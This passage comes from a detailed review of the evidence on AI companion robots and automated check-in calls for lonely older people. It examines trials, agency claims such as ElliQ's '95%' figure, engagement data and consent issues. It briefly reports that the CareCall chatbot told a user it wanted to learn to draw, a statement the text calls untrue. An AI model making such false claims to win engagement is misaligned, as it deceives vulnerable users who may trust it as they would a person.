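The 3.1-point difference is smaller than the 7 points that Murayama and Takase designed their trial to detect. They took that figure from an earlier trial of PARO and described a difference of that size as meaningful. The interval is entirely below 7 and reaches almost to zero, so the real benefit may be too small for anyone to notice. They suggest that the difference was smaller because Japanese people may be more inclined to suppress negative emotions, and because people living in the community have more varied lives than the care home residents in earlier trials. Either could be true, but the trial did not test them.

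Participants also knew which group they were in, so those who enjoyed the robot, or felt they ought to, might have rated themselves less lonely for that reason. The security company SECOM, which helped provide the service, funded the trial and helped collect the data. Its staff handed out the questionnaires when they installed and removed the robots. Participants filled in the forms themselves, the analysts did not know who was in which group, and SECOM had no part in the analysis. Even so, it would have been better for someone outside the company to hand out the questionnaires.

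The control group received no service, which also makes the result hard to interpret. The robot group got quizzes, reminders, messages from relatives, a new gadget and replies from human operators, and any of these might have helped. The trial could have tested whether conversation mattered by including a robot that gave only reminders, and whether human replies mattered by including a robot run by a language model.

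Murayama and Takase argue that their findings probably extend to other communication robots, including automated ones, because participants described similar experiences to people in studies of automated robots. This seems too optimistic, because they also report that human-written replies made the conversations feel authentic to participants. One 90-year-old woman found the conversations reassuring because they resembled talking to a person. If the benefit came from that resemblance, replacing the operators with a language model might remove it. The trial is good evidence for a service in which people write to lonely older people through a robot, but it does not test whether an AI could replace the people writing.

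Murayama and Takase asked participants how often they met or phoned friends, neighbours and relatives, and worked out a monthly total. It stayed at about 37 contacts in both groups, with a difference of 0.1 between them. There was therefore no sign that the robot displaced human contact, but the interval around that difference runs from 7.6 fewer contacts a month to 7.8 more, so the trial could have missed a loss of nearly two contacts a week. Four weeks is also probably too short for families to change how often they visit.

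### Effects on depression

The evidence at first looks firmer for depression than for loneliness. Gou and colleagues found a small, statistically significant improvement in depression (−0.25) across seven randomised trials. They rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate for depression and low for loneliness.

Much of this effect seems to come from mental exercise rather than company. In the largest of the seven trials, 142 people in Spain were given computerised cognitive exercises, and in the next largest, 135 people in South Korea were given cognitive training with a humanoid robot. When Gou and colleagues separated the trials by purpose, systems designed for cognitive training had an effect of −0.40 (−0.62 to −0.19), while those designed for companionship had an effect of −0.07 (−0.47 to 0.33). These intervals overlap, so the two kinds of system may not differ. But check-in chatbots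 belong with the companionship systems, for which the estimate is close to zero and quite uncertain.

The before-and-after effect on depression is larger, at 0.464, but the change in points is modest. Scores on the 15-item Geriatric Depression Scale fell by an average of 1.3 points in the seven studies that Satake and colleagues could compare directly. They compare this with an estimate that an individual's score has to change by about 1.95 points before the change probably exceeds measurement error. Some people may still have improved by 3 or 4 points, but regression to the mean applies to depression scores as well as loneliness scores.

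In the Tokyo trial, unlike Gou's, loneliness improved significantly but depression did not. Depression scores, on an eight-item scale from 0 to 24, fell by 1.3 points more in the robot group than in the control group, with a confidence interval from 3.3 points more to 0.7 points less. General wellbeing improved by 1.9 points on a 25-point scale (confidence interval 0.1 to 3.7). These outcomes may all have improved slightly, but a trial of 68 people was too small to show which of the changes were real.

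Papadopoulos and colleagues did not measure depression separately, but they found a significant difference in emotional wellbeing, on a scale from 0 to 100. It rose from 83.0 to 89.3 among residents with the culturally adapted robot and fell from 82.8 to 67.6 among those without one. Most of the gap comes from the decline in the control group. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that some of those residents may have been upset to see their neighbours get a robot. If so, part of the difference reflects disappointment in the control group rather than a benefit from the robot.

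The difference could also be due to chance. Papadopoulos and colleagues compared these two groups on 12 scores, and only this one differed significantly. If the robot had no effect and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. The scores overlap, so the real figure is probably lower, but one significant result out of 12 is weak evidence.

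### Two larger trials

The Seoul National University trial of twice-weekly care calls comes much closer to testing what local governments are buying. According to its ISRCTN registration, participants come from four welfare centres and all keep their usual visits and phone checks from care staff, so the trial measures whether automated calls add anything to human contact. It can't show what would happen if a council replaced the visits with calls, and a modest result would not rule out a larger benefit for people nobody visits.

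The main outcome is a short form of the UCLA Loneliness Scale. The researchers will also measure depression, wellbeing, cognitive function, frailty and how safe people feel. The trial is registered as double-blind, but participants will almost certainly notice whether a machine is phoning them, so their expectations could influence their answers in this trial too.

The researchers aimed for 294 participants and enrolled 400. Some of the 400 may be care workers, who could also take part because the trial measures their workload, stress and burnout. The registration doesn't give separate numbers for workers and older people. If 294 older people took part, split evenly between two groups, a simple comparison of final scores would have about an 80% chance of detecting a standardised effect of 0.33. An effect of 0.28, the size found in Tokyo, would be a little harder to detect, although adjusting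 for people's starting scores would help.

The trial was due to finish in March 2026, and the researchers intend to publish by the end of March 2027. The registry entry, last edited in August 2025, gives no results.

The other trial is in villages in Jiangsu province, China. *AI companion and the mental health of the elderly* (Huang, Qie and Sun, 2025) is a registered plan to recruit about 400 older people and randomly assign whole villages to an AI companion or no AI. The AI group learns to use the companion and is encouraged to talk to it at least once a day for six months. The registration describes no calls or prompts from the companion, so this is a trial of a companion chatbot rather than a check-in chatbot. Research assistants follow up with participants regularly, and if the control villages get fewer visits, the AI group could also benefit from the extra human company.

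Assigning villages makes it possible to look for spillovers, such as a neighbour feeling less lonely because her friend has cheered up. It also costs precision, because people in the same village resemble one another. The usual correction divides the number of participants by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of people per village and ρ is the correlation between people in the same village. With 20 people in each of 20 villages and a correlation of 0.05, the divisor is 1.95, and 400 participants carry about as much information as 205 assigned individually. The registration does not give the number of villages, so the real loss could be smaller or much larger.

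Huang and colleagues planned to finish their trial at the end of June 2026. They will measure loneliness, life satisfaction, happiness and self-rated health, but not depression. Their registry entry dates from December 2025, when the trial was still in development, and contains no results.

Neither registration lists a measure of emotional dependence or a standard measure of how much contact people have with friends and family. If a participant in Jiangsu became less lonely over the six months but also came to depend emotionally on the companion, the planned questionnaires would record only the improvement.

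## What do public programmes report, and how reliable are the figures?

Several public agencies bought these systems before any controlled trial of them had finished, so the agencies' own reports became the main evidence. The best-known figure comes from *NYSOFA's Rollout of AI Companion Robot ElliQ Shows 95% Reduction in Loneliness* (2023), a press release that the New York State Office for the Aging (NYSOFA) and the robot's maker issued jointly that August. The figure was still circulating in March 2026, when Hoodline repeated it.

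### What the 95% measures

Taken literally, the headline means loneliness fell by 95%, which is impossible on the usual scales. A score can fall by at most 67% on the three-item UCLA scale (from 9 to 3) and 75% on the 20-item version (from 80 to 20).

The 95% is almost certainly a share of people. Greg Olsen, then the agency's acting director, said in September 2023 that 95% of users reported a reduction in loneliness (Fry, 2023, *She was overwhelmed with loneliness after losing her husband of 65 years*). But the same month he also described a 95% reduction in loneliness overall (WAMC, 2023, *New York matches AI robots to isolated seniors*).

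The two versions can differ greatly. Suppose 100 people average 50 points on the 20-item scale, and 95 of them improve by one point while the other five stay the same. Then 95% of people are less lonely, but the average score has fallen by less than 2%.

Broadbent and colleagues report that the sample was 107 people who had owned ElliQ for at least 30 days, so the headline figure comes from about 102 favourable answers. New York had given robots to more than 300 people by late September 2023, and the sample could not include anyone who returned theirs in the first month.

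Broadbent and colleagues do not quote the question behind the 95% figure. It was probably the loneliness item on the CoBot-I-7, a short questionnaire about the effects of companion robots. On that item, people rate how far they agree that they feel less lonely when the robot is with them. Intuition Robotics was using the questionnaire in a wider survey of ElliQ's users, which had the same 30-day threshold and included some of the 107 New Yorkers.

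This result is much easier to achieve than a fall in scores on the UCLA loneliness scale. Someone might strongly agree because the robot cheers them up, but still feel lonely as often as they did before it arrived. The item also encourages agreement because it gives people a favourable statement instead of asking whether they feel more lonely, less lonely or about the same. In the wider survey, ElliQ itself presented the questions, so people who had grown fond of the robot may have been reluctant to criticise it.

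New York's intake assessments included questions such as "How often do you feel that no one really knows you well?", according to WAMC. If the agency had asked these again after six months, it could have reported a change in score. That would have been a better measure than the 95% figure, but none of the accounts of that figure includes one.

Even a change in score would have needed a comparison group, because of regression to the mean and because people's circumstances change. Dorothy Elicati, an 84-year-old New Yorker whom Fry interviewed, lost her husband in November 2022 and got her ElliQ robot about six months later. She wonders whether she would have made it through without it. Perhaps she wouldn't have, but many widows feel somewhat better by the end of the first year even without a robot.

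### Heavy use at a low price

New York's other headline figures are about engagement. Hoodline reports that active users interacted with ElliQ about 37 times a day, for a total of roughly 23 minutes. That averages about 37 seconds per interaction, so most are probably greetings, reminders and short exchanges, and the robot starts many of them. The figures also leave out people who have stopped using ElliQ, because they cover only active users.

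Olsen called the programme cost-effective. WAMC put the cost at $1.4 million over two years, or about $1,680 for each of the 834 robots then planned, which is about $70 a month. That is cheap compared with regular visits from a paid carer, but cost-effectiveness also depends on how much the robots reduce loneliness, which the 95% figure doesn't show.

### The survey behind the company's claims

The wider survey covered 15 programmes in the United States and Canada, including New York's. Intuition Robotics approached 278 users, and 173 of them (62%) responded. On average, they had registered more than nine months earlier. Broadbent and colleagues report that:

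- 80% agreed or strongly agreed that they were less lonely in the robot's company;
- 74% rated their quality of life as better or very much better than before it arrived;
- 56% agreed or strongly agreed that it helped them connect to other people.

Respondents had used the robot on more days than non-respondents, so they probably liked it more. About 138 of the 173 respondents (80%) felt less lonely, but the share among all 278 people approached could be anywhere from 50%, if none of the 105 non-respondents felt less lonely, to 87%, if all of them did. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to feel less lonely, the share would be about 65%. Broadbent and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend following up the non-respondents.

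The company reports a higher figure from the same survey. In *The Results Are In*, a post on ElliQ's blog, Andruszkiewicz (2023) describes the same 173 responses from 278 users but says that the robot reduced loneliness for 95.9% of respondents. That is about 166 people, 28 more than in the academic paper. Andruszkiewicz does not explain the difference. The company may also have counted a milder answer, such as "somewhat agree". In the paper, including people who answered "somewhat better" raises the share reporting a better quality of life from 74% to 90%. If New York also counted milder answers, its 95% would be nearer 80% on the paper's stricter definition.

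Intuition Robotics was involved in most stages of this research. In *CoBot-I-7 scale study finds that Intuition Robotics’ ElliQ provides companionship* (Demaitre, 2024), Broadbent said the study was "primarily run by the company itself". Dor Skuler, the company's chief executive, is a co-author of the paper. Three of the academic co-authors also helped develop the questionnaire, according to Duke Today's *Could AI-Powered Robot Companions Combat Human Loneliness?* (2023). The answers may still be accurate, but they would be easier to trust if someone with no stake in the robot or the questionnaire had repeated the survey.

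Some descriptions also make the study sound stronger than it was. Demaitre writes that it had "randomized controls", and Andruszkiewicz refers to a "randomized group of users", but the paper describes no control group and calls for randomised trials. At most, the company may have picked users at random to receive the questionnaire, which would make the sample more representative but would not show what effect the robot had on them.

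Demaitre takes the 56% as evidence that robots help people engage with one another rather than replacing human contact. The evidence is weak because the survey did not measure how many contacts people had, and a person can gain some contacts while losing others. WAMC interviewed one New York user, Rosemary Uzzo, who had found a Facebook group of other ElliQ owners and hoped to organise gatherings. Another user, Martha Lipham, had skipped bingo night at her apartment complex to chat with the robot, which she preferred to the other players. Lipham might well agree that she feels less lonely with ElliQ, and her answer would count as a success in the survey.

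An earlier company survey, Intuition Robotics' *2022 ElliQ Impact Report* (2022), was smaller and even more favourable. Forty users opted to answer questions online or by phone. Most agreed that ElliQ increased companionship and decreased loneliness, and the rest gave neutral answers. The company says it used the standard UCLA loneliness scale, but it reports agreement with statements about ElliQ, not UCLA scores. The respondents had volunteered and had kept the robot for an average of 221 days, so they probably included few people who disliked it.

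### Washington State, and research from outside the company

The Olympic Area Agency on Aging, which serves four counties in western Washington State, selected 20 rural older people to have ElliQ free for a year, according to OPB's *Would you leave grandma with a companion robot?* (2023). BriefGlance's *Washington Taps AI Companion to Bolster At-Home Medicaid Care* later reported that here too 95% of the pilot's users felt less lonely, while 100% found the robot useful for their wellness and 43% felt safer and less anxious.

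If all 20 people answered, 95% is 19 of them. With so few answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 75% to nearly 100%, and that doesn't account for bias. The 43% figure can't come from 20 answers, since eight people would be 40% and nine would be 45%. The pilot may have grown, or the percentages may be based on different numbers of people.

Independent research on ElliQ is scarce. Kang, Kim and Pelish, in *Interaction with ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Companion Robot among Older People* (2026), interviewed nine people who had received the robot from a local office for the aging. The participants found it helpful for loneliness but not for physical health. Seven had kept it, and two, whose concerns included invasion of privacy, had returned it. The office passed on contact details only for people who agreed, so nine interviews can't show how common returns are. But they include people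 who returned the robot, whom a survey of established users could easily miss. For example, if 20 in 100 recipients returned the robot within a month and 80% of the others felt less lonely, it would have helped 64 of the original 100.

The University of Texas Medical Branch was recruiting people aged 65 and over in October 2026 to live with the ElliQ robot for about eight weeks, according to the Sealy Center on Aging's *The Future of Aging at Home Starts Here* (2026). The main aim is to learn how people use the robot and what doesn't fit into their day. Melissa Morrow, who leads the study, says that if ElliQ doesn't suit someone, "that is a finding too". The study could therefore correct the bias towards satisfied users. But the announcement describes no comparison group, so the study probably won't show how much the robot changes loneliness.

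The second study is better designed for that purpose. Under its registered plan, Veeva's *Effects of a Proactive Social Robot for Older Adults in Reducing Loneliness*, participants answer questionnaires before and after an eight-week wait, then again after living with ElliQ for eight weeks. Much of any regression to the mean should happen during the wait, so a further fall in loneliness with the robot would be more convincing than New York's figure. That fall could still reflect the robot's novelty or a wish to please the researchers, and eight weeks is too short to show whether a benefit lasts.

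Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues (2026) write in *Building a companion* that longitudinal datasets on older adults' use of AI tools do not yet exist. The co-authors include Skuler and another Intuition Robotics employee, so even people close to the company accept that this evidence is missing.

### South Korea's dolls and voice programmes

The 2025 South Korean study of Hyodol dolls covered 278 older people over six months, longer than any of the completed trials of conversational systems described above. It examined depressive symptoms, not loneliness. Only a comparison with similar people who had no doll could show whether the doll caused any improvement.

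Other data on Hyodol are less encouraging. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* summarises a study that sorted the doll's users into three types by how they engaged with it. Loneliness and depression scores fell in some groups, but the changes were not statistically significant. Dividing users into groups leaves fewer people in each, so the study may have missed a real benefit. A difference between the groups would also have been hard to interpret, because people already in better spirits may talk to the doll more.

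In Pyeongchang, a mountainous rural county, researchers evaluated a voice programme with 214 people and found no significant fall in the overall burden on caregivers. Local governments often buy such systems to relieve overstretched carers. Everyone in the study received the programme, so there was no comparison group, and the study could have missed a benefit. The burden on carers tends to grow as people become frailer, so it might have risen without the programme. But the study gives councils no good reason to expect that a voice system will reduce carers' overall burden.

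Another study in the scoping review, apparently the 2026 Korean care-robot study mentioned among the trials, did have a comparison group. Researchers allocated 30 older people living alone to a care robot and 30 to a control group for two months. Changes in social isolation, loneliness and depression differed significantly between the groups, which the review counts as a positive result. This is better evidence than any of the user surveys, although the review does not report whether allocation was random. If the researchers gave the robots to the people keenest to have one, the groups may have differed from the start.

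The weaknesses affect the figures in different ways:

| Figure | Who is counted | Comparison group | What the figure records | Who supplied the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York: 95% | 107 people with at least 30 days' use | None | Probably agreement with a favourable statement | State agency and the seller |
| ElliQ survey: 80% | 173 of 278 users approached, the more active ones | None | Agreement with a favourable statement | Mainly the seller |
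| ElliQ, 2022: nobody disagreed | 40 volunteers with at least 30 days' use | None | Agreement with favourable statements | The seller |
| Washington: 95% | Pilot users, initially 20 | None described | Share who reported less loneliness | Local agency |
| Pyeongchang: no significant fall | 214 people | None | Overall caregiver burden | Programme evaluation |
| Care robot: significant difference | 60 people living alone | 30 people | Changes in isolation, loneliness and depression | Researchers |

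### Do the calls find emergencies?

Regular check-ins may also reveal that someone is ill, hungry or out of money, which is an argument for these programmes that doesn't depend on loneliness scores.

The most useful figures come from the Gyeonggi Province calls described earlier. Workers there identified 15 people with signs of crisis, about one for every 31 missed calls, or one for every 393 calls made. Automated dialling costs little, so this rate could be worthwhile for a welfare office with too few staff to phone everyone.

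However, the figure doesn't show how many crises the service missed. The 15 people it found could be a quarter of those on its list who had a crisis in those two months, or nearly all of them. It also doesn't show how many of the 15 would have got help anyway, from a relative, a neighbour or a scheduled visit. Much of the benefit may also come from staff following up rather than from the conversation. A recorded message that asks people to press 1 if they are well would also produce missed calls, which workers could follow up in the same way.

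The evidence for ElliQ consists of individual cases. Fry reports that when Elicati fell in her TV room, the robot heard her call and phoned her neighbour and then her daughter. She was shaken but unharmed. Skuler described a more serious case in AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health*. A woman repeatedly told ElliQ that she felt unwell, and the robot asked her permission to alert her contact. She went to hospital, where doctors treated her for a urinary infection that had become sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

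Cases like these show that a companion robot can bring help, which matters a good deal to someone who lives alone. But they reach the press because they ended well. A company has little reason to publicise a fall that its robot did not detect, and a reporter is unlikely to hear of it. Both women were also conscious and able to speak. Skuler says the robot does nothing without the user's permission. This protects privacy, but it could leave someone who has collapsed without help unless they had agreed to alerts in advance.

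Finding unmet needs also depends on what people are willing to tell a machine. Elicati says she loves ElliQ but doesn't share anything too personal with it, because she doesn't quite trust a listening device. If she were running short of money for food, she might not tell the robot.

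## How do older people respond when the machine speaks first?

Most older people who sign up for automated calls answer at least some of them. In Jeongeup, a rural area of South Korea, 2,990 people agreed to receive weekly calls from CareCall. Their average age was 78, and 36% lived alone. Each received 12 or 13 calls over three months, and about 335 people (11.2%) never answered any, as Choi, Khor and colleagues report in *Who is left behind?* (2026).

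Choi and colleagues used regression to estimate how each characteristic related to answering, holding the others constant. People were more likely never to answer if they lived with others, had lower incomes or had more difficulty with everyday activities. In a second analysis, of how many calls people missed, those who were older, lived alone or had more symptoms of depression missed fewer, while smartphone owners missed more. Frequency of contact with family and friends was not significantly related to either outcome.

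The more depressed participants answered more often, which is encouraging because depression tends to reduce people's initiative. They may have valued the calls, or they may just have been at home more.

The people who never answered are a bigger concern. People who struggle to move around are more likely to fall, and people on low incomes are more likely to run short of food, so the calls failed to reach some of those who most needed checking on. Choi and colleagues call for interviews to find out why they didn't answer. Some may not have heard the phone or reached it in time, and others may have agreed to the calls only to please the official who asked. Following up every missed call would also take a lot of staff time, because these 335 people missed about 4,000 calls, at 12 each.

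### Answering without saying much

People can answer every call and still have hardly any conversation. In *Typologies of older adult engagement with AI check-in calls* (2026), Khor and Choi analysed the recordings and transcripts of 2,727 CareCall users in Jeongeup. They measured 17 features, including the share of calls completed, the variety of words, emotional tone and silence, and used a statistical method to group people with similar patterns:

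- **Silent users (24%)** answered reliably but spoke little.
- **Task-oriented users (23%)** kept their calls brief and efficient.
- **Expressive users (16%)** were highly engaged and spoke at length.
- **Positive users (15%)** took part steadily and sounded cheerful.
- **Inconsistent users (12%)** said little and spoke hesitantly.
- **Disengaged users (9%)** rarely responded.

The call can't be much of a conversation for the silent users. A few words might still matter to someone who hears no other voice that day, but these data can't show whether they do.

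Khor and Choi found that smartphone owners were more engaged, while Choi and colleagues found that they answered fewer calls. Both findings could be true, because smartphone owners may be out more often and miss calls, but talk freely when they do answer. Khor and Choi also appear not to have adjusted for age or health, so smartphone owners may have talked more because they were younger or fitter.

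### What CareCall's users valued

Besides interviewing CareCall's developers and Seoul's part-time workers, Jo and colleagues observed focus groups with 14 users and interviewed five of them. (The study's total of 34 participants seems to count these five twice.) The users were in their fifties and sixties, 12 of the 14 were men, and none had missed more than a week of calls in two months. Their views may differ from those of an 80-year-old woman or someone who gave up on the service.

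These users liked being asked about themselves. One appreciated a question about why they had slept badly. Another, who was sketching when the phone rang, was delighted when CareCall replied that it wanted to learn to draw too. The reply was untrue, but it made him want to say more about his work.

Some users also found CareCall's calls less of a burden than contact with people. One said friends who phone might suggest dinner, which is hard to turn down when you are depressed. Another felt sorry for a public health officer who had to call at the weekend. A chatbot creates no such obligations, which may explain why some withdrawn people answer it. However, dinner with a friend might have helped the depressed person more than a chatbot's call. One user expected CareCall to reduce some people's contact with others.

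The main complaint was repetition. CareCall had no memory at the time, so it asked the same general questions every week, and one man said he always felt as if he were talking to a stranger. Workers were embarrassed to hear it ask people with severe back pain whether they had exercised.

The calls saved the workers time but also created new demands. One worker said that phoning all 26 of her people twice a week would have been exhausting, and the recordings helped the team see who needed attention. But users asked CareCall for meal deliveries, refrigerator repairs, money for treatment and someone to go with them to the doctor, and Seoul's part-time workers could only pass these requests on.

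Some of the emotional benefit came from the workers. One recalled that a few people cried when she phoned, because they would otherwise not have spoken to anyone that day. The pilot added automated calls to the checks officials already made, so users' gratitude may partly reflect the extra human attention.

### Does it help if the system remembers?

After Naver added long-term memory to CareCall, Jo and colleagues analysed 1,252 calls with 147 people in their forties or older, 66 of whom had the version with memory and 81 the earlier version. People in the memory group gave details about their health in 59% of calls, compared with 27% in the other group, and expressed appreciation in 88%, compared with 50%. Their calls were also longer, averaging 88 seconds rather than 75.

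These differences probably exaggerate the effect of memory. The two groups lived in different municipalities and were not randomly assigned. Jo and colleagues also excluded the 27 people in the memory group who had received no memory-based questions. People who say little give the system little to store, so this exclusion probably removed some of the quietest people from the memory group only.

Individual calls show how memory might change someone's attitude. A woman whose version of CareCall had no memory thought the calls were a recording, told the system to stop, and hung up without a word on each of the next four. A man in the memory group also began by asking angrily whether he was talking to an answering machine. Two calls later, CareCall asked about his back pain, and he started to share more, eventually mentioning that he took psychiatric medication.

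Jo and colleagues interviewed nine CareCall users aged 61 to 81, most of whom had received calls for ten months. An 81-year-old woman found CareCall more caring than people because even family members forget things. A 76-year-old man put off errands on Tuesday afternoons so he would be home for its call.

Memory did not always help. Repeated questions about chronic pain frustrated some people by reminding them that they would not get better. In nearly a quarter of calls in both groups, people ignored something CareCall had said. Jo and colleagues attributed this mainly to the chatbot and the person talking over each other, which memory can't fix.

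### Why speak first, and why people object

The argument for proactive contact is that a system that waits will miss the people who need it most. Loneliness and depression can make people withdraw, and withdrawn people are unlikely to open an app and start chatting. Sidner (2013) described an early attempt to solve this problem with an "always on" companion for isolated older people, which used a camera and a motion sensor to detect when someone was nearby. It could then start a conversation without the person having to log in.

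The Jeongeup results fit this argument, because people who lived alone or were more depressed answered more calls. But nobody offered the same people a system that waited for them to start the conversation, and many might have used that too.

Many older people dislike being prompted. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* (Irfan, Kuoppamäki and Skantze, 2024) cites earlier studies in which people found proactive robots rude, intrusive or patronising, or saw them as a threat to their independence. A woman who has managed her own pills for twenty years may take a daily reminder to mean that she no longer can. The wording can also offend, whoever starts the conversation. CareCall's developers were alarmed when it told someone, in effect, to stay healthy so as not to burden their family.

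Irfan and colleagues held workshops with 28 Swedish-speaking people aged 65 or over, who wanted a robot to take the initiative when they were alone and stay in the background when they had company. This would avoid some interruptions but could create a privacy problem. One idea was for the robot to listen quietly to a game with friends and talk about it with its owner afterwards. The friends might object to that more than to an interruption. The participants saw only a two-minute demonstration of a robot, so they were describing what they expected to like.

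*Large language model-supported companion robots for loneliness in older people* (Satake, 2026) reports on focus groups with 17 older Londoners and on eight people in Osaka who had a robot at home for a week. The Osaka participants had mild cognitive impairment, meaning problems with memory or thinking that are less severe than dementia. Participants thought the robot could help lonely people, but whether they would accept it depended on practical details such as how quickly it replied, whether it took turns properly and how much they could control it. Some worried that it might replace human contact. A week is too short to show whether the robot's prompts would become tiresome.

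Older people's wish for control also appears in the wider research. *Conversational Agents for Older Adults' Health* (An, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a review of 72 papers, found that acceptance was generally low, partly because older people worried about their privacy and independence. They wanted full control over the systems.

These objections matter, but they may not come from the people check-in services most need to reach. The studies that An and colleagues reviewed mostly recruited women and highly educated people, and the Swedish volunteers were able and willing to attend a two-hour workshop at a university. Broadbent and colleagues, who acknowledge that ElliQ's prompts annoyed some owners, say the robot best suits people who live alone and don't consider themselves socially active. That matches the pattern in Jeongeup, though the company that makes the robot has an interest in the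 claim. Isolated people may still dislike being prompted but put up with it because they have little other company.

### Has anyone tested the effect of speaking first?

No full-scale trial has isolated the effect of speaking first. The closest evidence is an exploratory pilot by Ring, Barry and colleagues (2013), *Addressing loneliness and isolation in older adults*, in which a conversational system reduced loneliness more when it started conversations with older people than when it waited for them to begin. The pilot makes the right comparison, but it can only suggest that an effect exists, and its system predates large language models by several years.

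Even a larger version of that pilot would not show whether any benefit came from the system speaking first or from the extra conversation, because a system that starts conversations will usually have more of them. The difference may not matter to a council choosing between two services, since the purpose of calling withdrawn people is to get them to talk more. It matters more to a designer deciding how often to prompt someone who already talks to the system every day.

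*A Randomized Controlled Trial of Robotic Support for Enhanced Well-being (RoSEW)*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of a trial registry entry, describes a plan to assign 60 care home residents in China to one of three groups. The first would spend time with LOVOT, a small wheeled robot, in a quiet mode in which it stayed still and responded only to touch. The second would have the same robot in an active mode, in which it approached and followed people, and the third would have no robot. Any difference between the two modes could have come from the robot's movement or sounds as well as its initiative. LOVOT also coos and beeps rather than talking, so the trial would have provided little evidence about phone calls.

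A later copy of the entry, on Syfrah (2025), describes a different trial under the same registration number. It compares a LOVOT that participants help to personalise with a standard LOVOT and with usual care, among people aged 65 or over at a community centre in Fuzhou. Chang and colleagues also describe this version in their protocol, so it is probably the trial that went ahead. Both robots approach people unprompted, so comparing them tests the effect of personalisation. According to the later copy, the first participant joined in May 2025, before the researchers registered either version. If they changed the design after recruitment began, the results will be harder to interpret.

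Other trials compare a system that speaks first with no system, as Murayama and Takase did in Tokyo, or with usual care, as the Seoul trial registered on ISRCTN does. If these systems reduce loneliness, the trials can't show whether a system that waited for the user to speak would have done as well.

### What autonomy means here

Autonomy is more than the freedom to refuse a call. In *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction*, Jiaxin An (2025) distinguishes four aspects, which apply to a check-in service roughly as follows:

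- **Making decisions:** the person chooses whether to take part and what to disclose.
- **Pursuing goals:** the service helps with something the person wants, such as walking more, and not only with what a council wants to know.
- **Keeping control:** the person can change the time of the calls, switch off prompts and limit who hears the recordings.
- **Acting responsibly towards others:** the person can balance talking to the system with seeing people, and can consider how it affects those who share the home.

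An found no studies of older people's health that explicitly addressed the last of these. On control, An cites research in which many older people preferred systems that respond only when prompted. Some liked proactive features such as exercise reminders, but insisted on being able to turn them off.

Giving older people control over check-in calls is hard to reconcile with keeping them safe. If a call goes unanswered, a worker may come to the door. This is necessary if the person has fallen, but it means someone who just wants a quiet morning can't ignore the phone without risking a visit.

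People can also exercise autonomy by accepting help. An draws on a feminist account in which people remain autonomous when they delegate a task to somebody who carries out their decision. A man who asks his daughter to arrange a daily call has made a choice about his own life. If she arranges it without asking him, she has made that choice for him, even if the calls are identical.

### Consent when memory fails

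To consent, a person must understand and weigh what they are agreeing to. A diagnosis of cognitive impairment isn't enough to tell whether someone can do this. Many people with mild impairment can decide about a weekly phone call, and someone with dementia may be able to decide in the morning but not in the evening.

Because proactive calls continue long after a person has agreed to them, the person may forget what they were told at sign-up. A woman with dementia may have forgotten by the third call that CareCall is an AI, and might then tell it things she would say only to a person. Every call could begin with a reminder, although that could become tedious for everybody else.

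There is little evidence on how people with impairments experience such calls. Murayama and Takase excluded them from the Tokyo trial, and Satake's Osaka group had only eight people. Some municipalities have still wanted CareCall for residents with early dementia. One of its designers worried that if such a person mentioned being forgetful, the system would reply that it happens to everyone, when it should ask follow-up questions.

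Chang's protocol allows a relative or other proxy to consent for people who can't consent for themselves. A proxy may know the person's wishes well, but a worried son may also be glad of the reassurance for himself. The proxy might be agreeing to the script for the trial's personalised group, in which staff tell participants that the robot remembers them, and a participant who could not consent may well believe this.

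Even when a proxy has consented, someone still has to notice when the person wants to stop. In the Canadian care homes described in *Ethical considerations in the use of social robots for supporting mental health*, relatives, students or staff support residents during robot sessions, so they can end a session if a resident becomes upset. But nobody is there when an automated call upsets a person with dementia who lives alone. The only signs may be silence, an angry reply or a hang-up, and a worker has to recognise these as a possible refusal rather than schedule the next call as usual.

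## Does regular use lead to emotional dependence?

The Guangzhou survey comes closest to answering this question, because it measured both loneliness and emotional dependence among people aged 60 or over. The 168 people who used conversational AI for company were less lonely than the 259 who didn't, but among the users, those who depended on it more were lonelier.

Chen and colleagues found that users averaged 5.01 on the three-item UCLA scale and non-users 5.87, even though users had weaker human ties, with an average Lubben score of 14.4 against 16.6. The gap widened when Chen and colleagues held human ties, age, health, recent bereavement and other circumstances constant. It also varied with the strength of people's ties:

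difference in loneliness = −1.175 + 0.587 × (Lubben score − 15.7) ÷ 5

At a Lubben score of 12 out of 30, just above the range for a limited network, the difference is −1.61 points. It shrinks to −0.67 at a score of 20 and disappears at about 26. People with few confidants may get more out of talking to a chatbot. But well-connected people also tend to have lower loneliness scores to begin with, which leaves less room for a difference.

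Among users, each extra point of dependence on the 1-to-5 scale was associated with 0.75 more points of loneliness (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 1.01), after adjusting for how often people used AI. Frequency of use had no clear relationship with loneliness, so counting conversations would not have identified the lonelier users.

### How both results can hold

A group can be less lonely than average and still include some very lonely people. The average user scored 2.69 for dependence and 5.01 for loneliness. If loneliness is 0.75 points higher for each additional point of dependence, a user with a dependence score of about 3.8 would be as lonely as the average non-user. If dependence scores followed a bell curve, about one in ten users would score above that level. This calculation is only a rough guide because it mixes raw averages with an adjusted estimate.

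Chen and colleagues questioned each person only once, so neither result shows that AI changed anyone's loneliness. The 1.175-point difference in the first result is about 0.70 standard deviations, two and a half times the effect in the Tokyo trial, where human operators wrote the robot's replies. Chatting to Doubao is unlikely to do that much more good, so some of the difference probably comes from the kind of people who use it.

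Users were better educated than non-users and more confident with smartphone apps. Chen and colleagues adjusted for both, but could not adjust for everything that leads someone to try a chatbot and keep using it. The survey asked only about the previous three months, so anyone who had tried a chatbot before then, found it no comfort and given up would count as a non-user. The people still using AI may therefore be mainly those it suited.

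Dependence and loneliness could each cause the other. A lonely person may rely on a chatbot because they have nobody else to calm them down, or relying on it may leave them with less energy for their friends. Depression could also cause both, since a depressed person is likely to feel isolated and to agree that they find it hard to manage their emotions without the chatbot.

The survey's sample limits how far its findings apply to other older people. Chen and colleagues recruited through six community health centres, which they chose partly because staff were willing to help. People who rarely leave home, whom check-in services most aim to reach, were probably less likely to take part.

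### Relief that lasts for an evening

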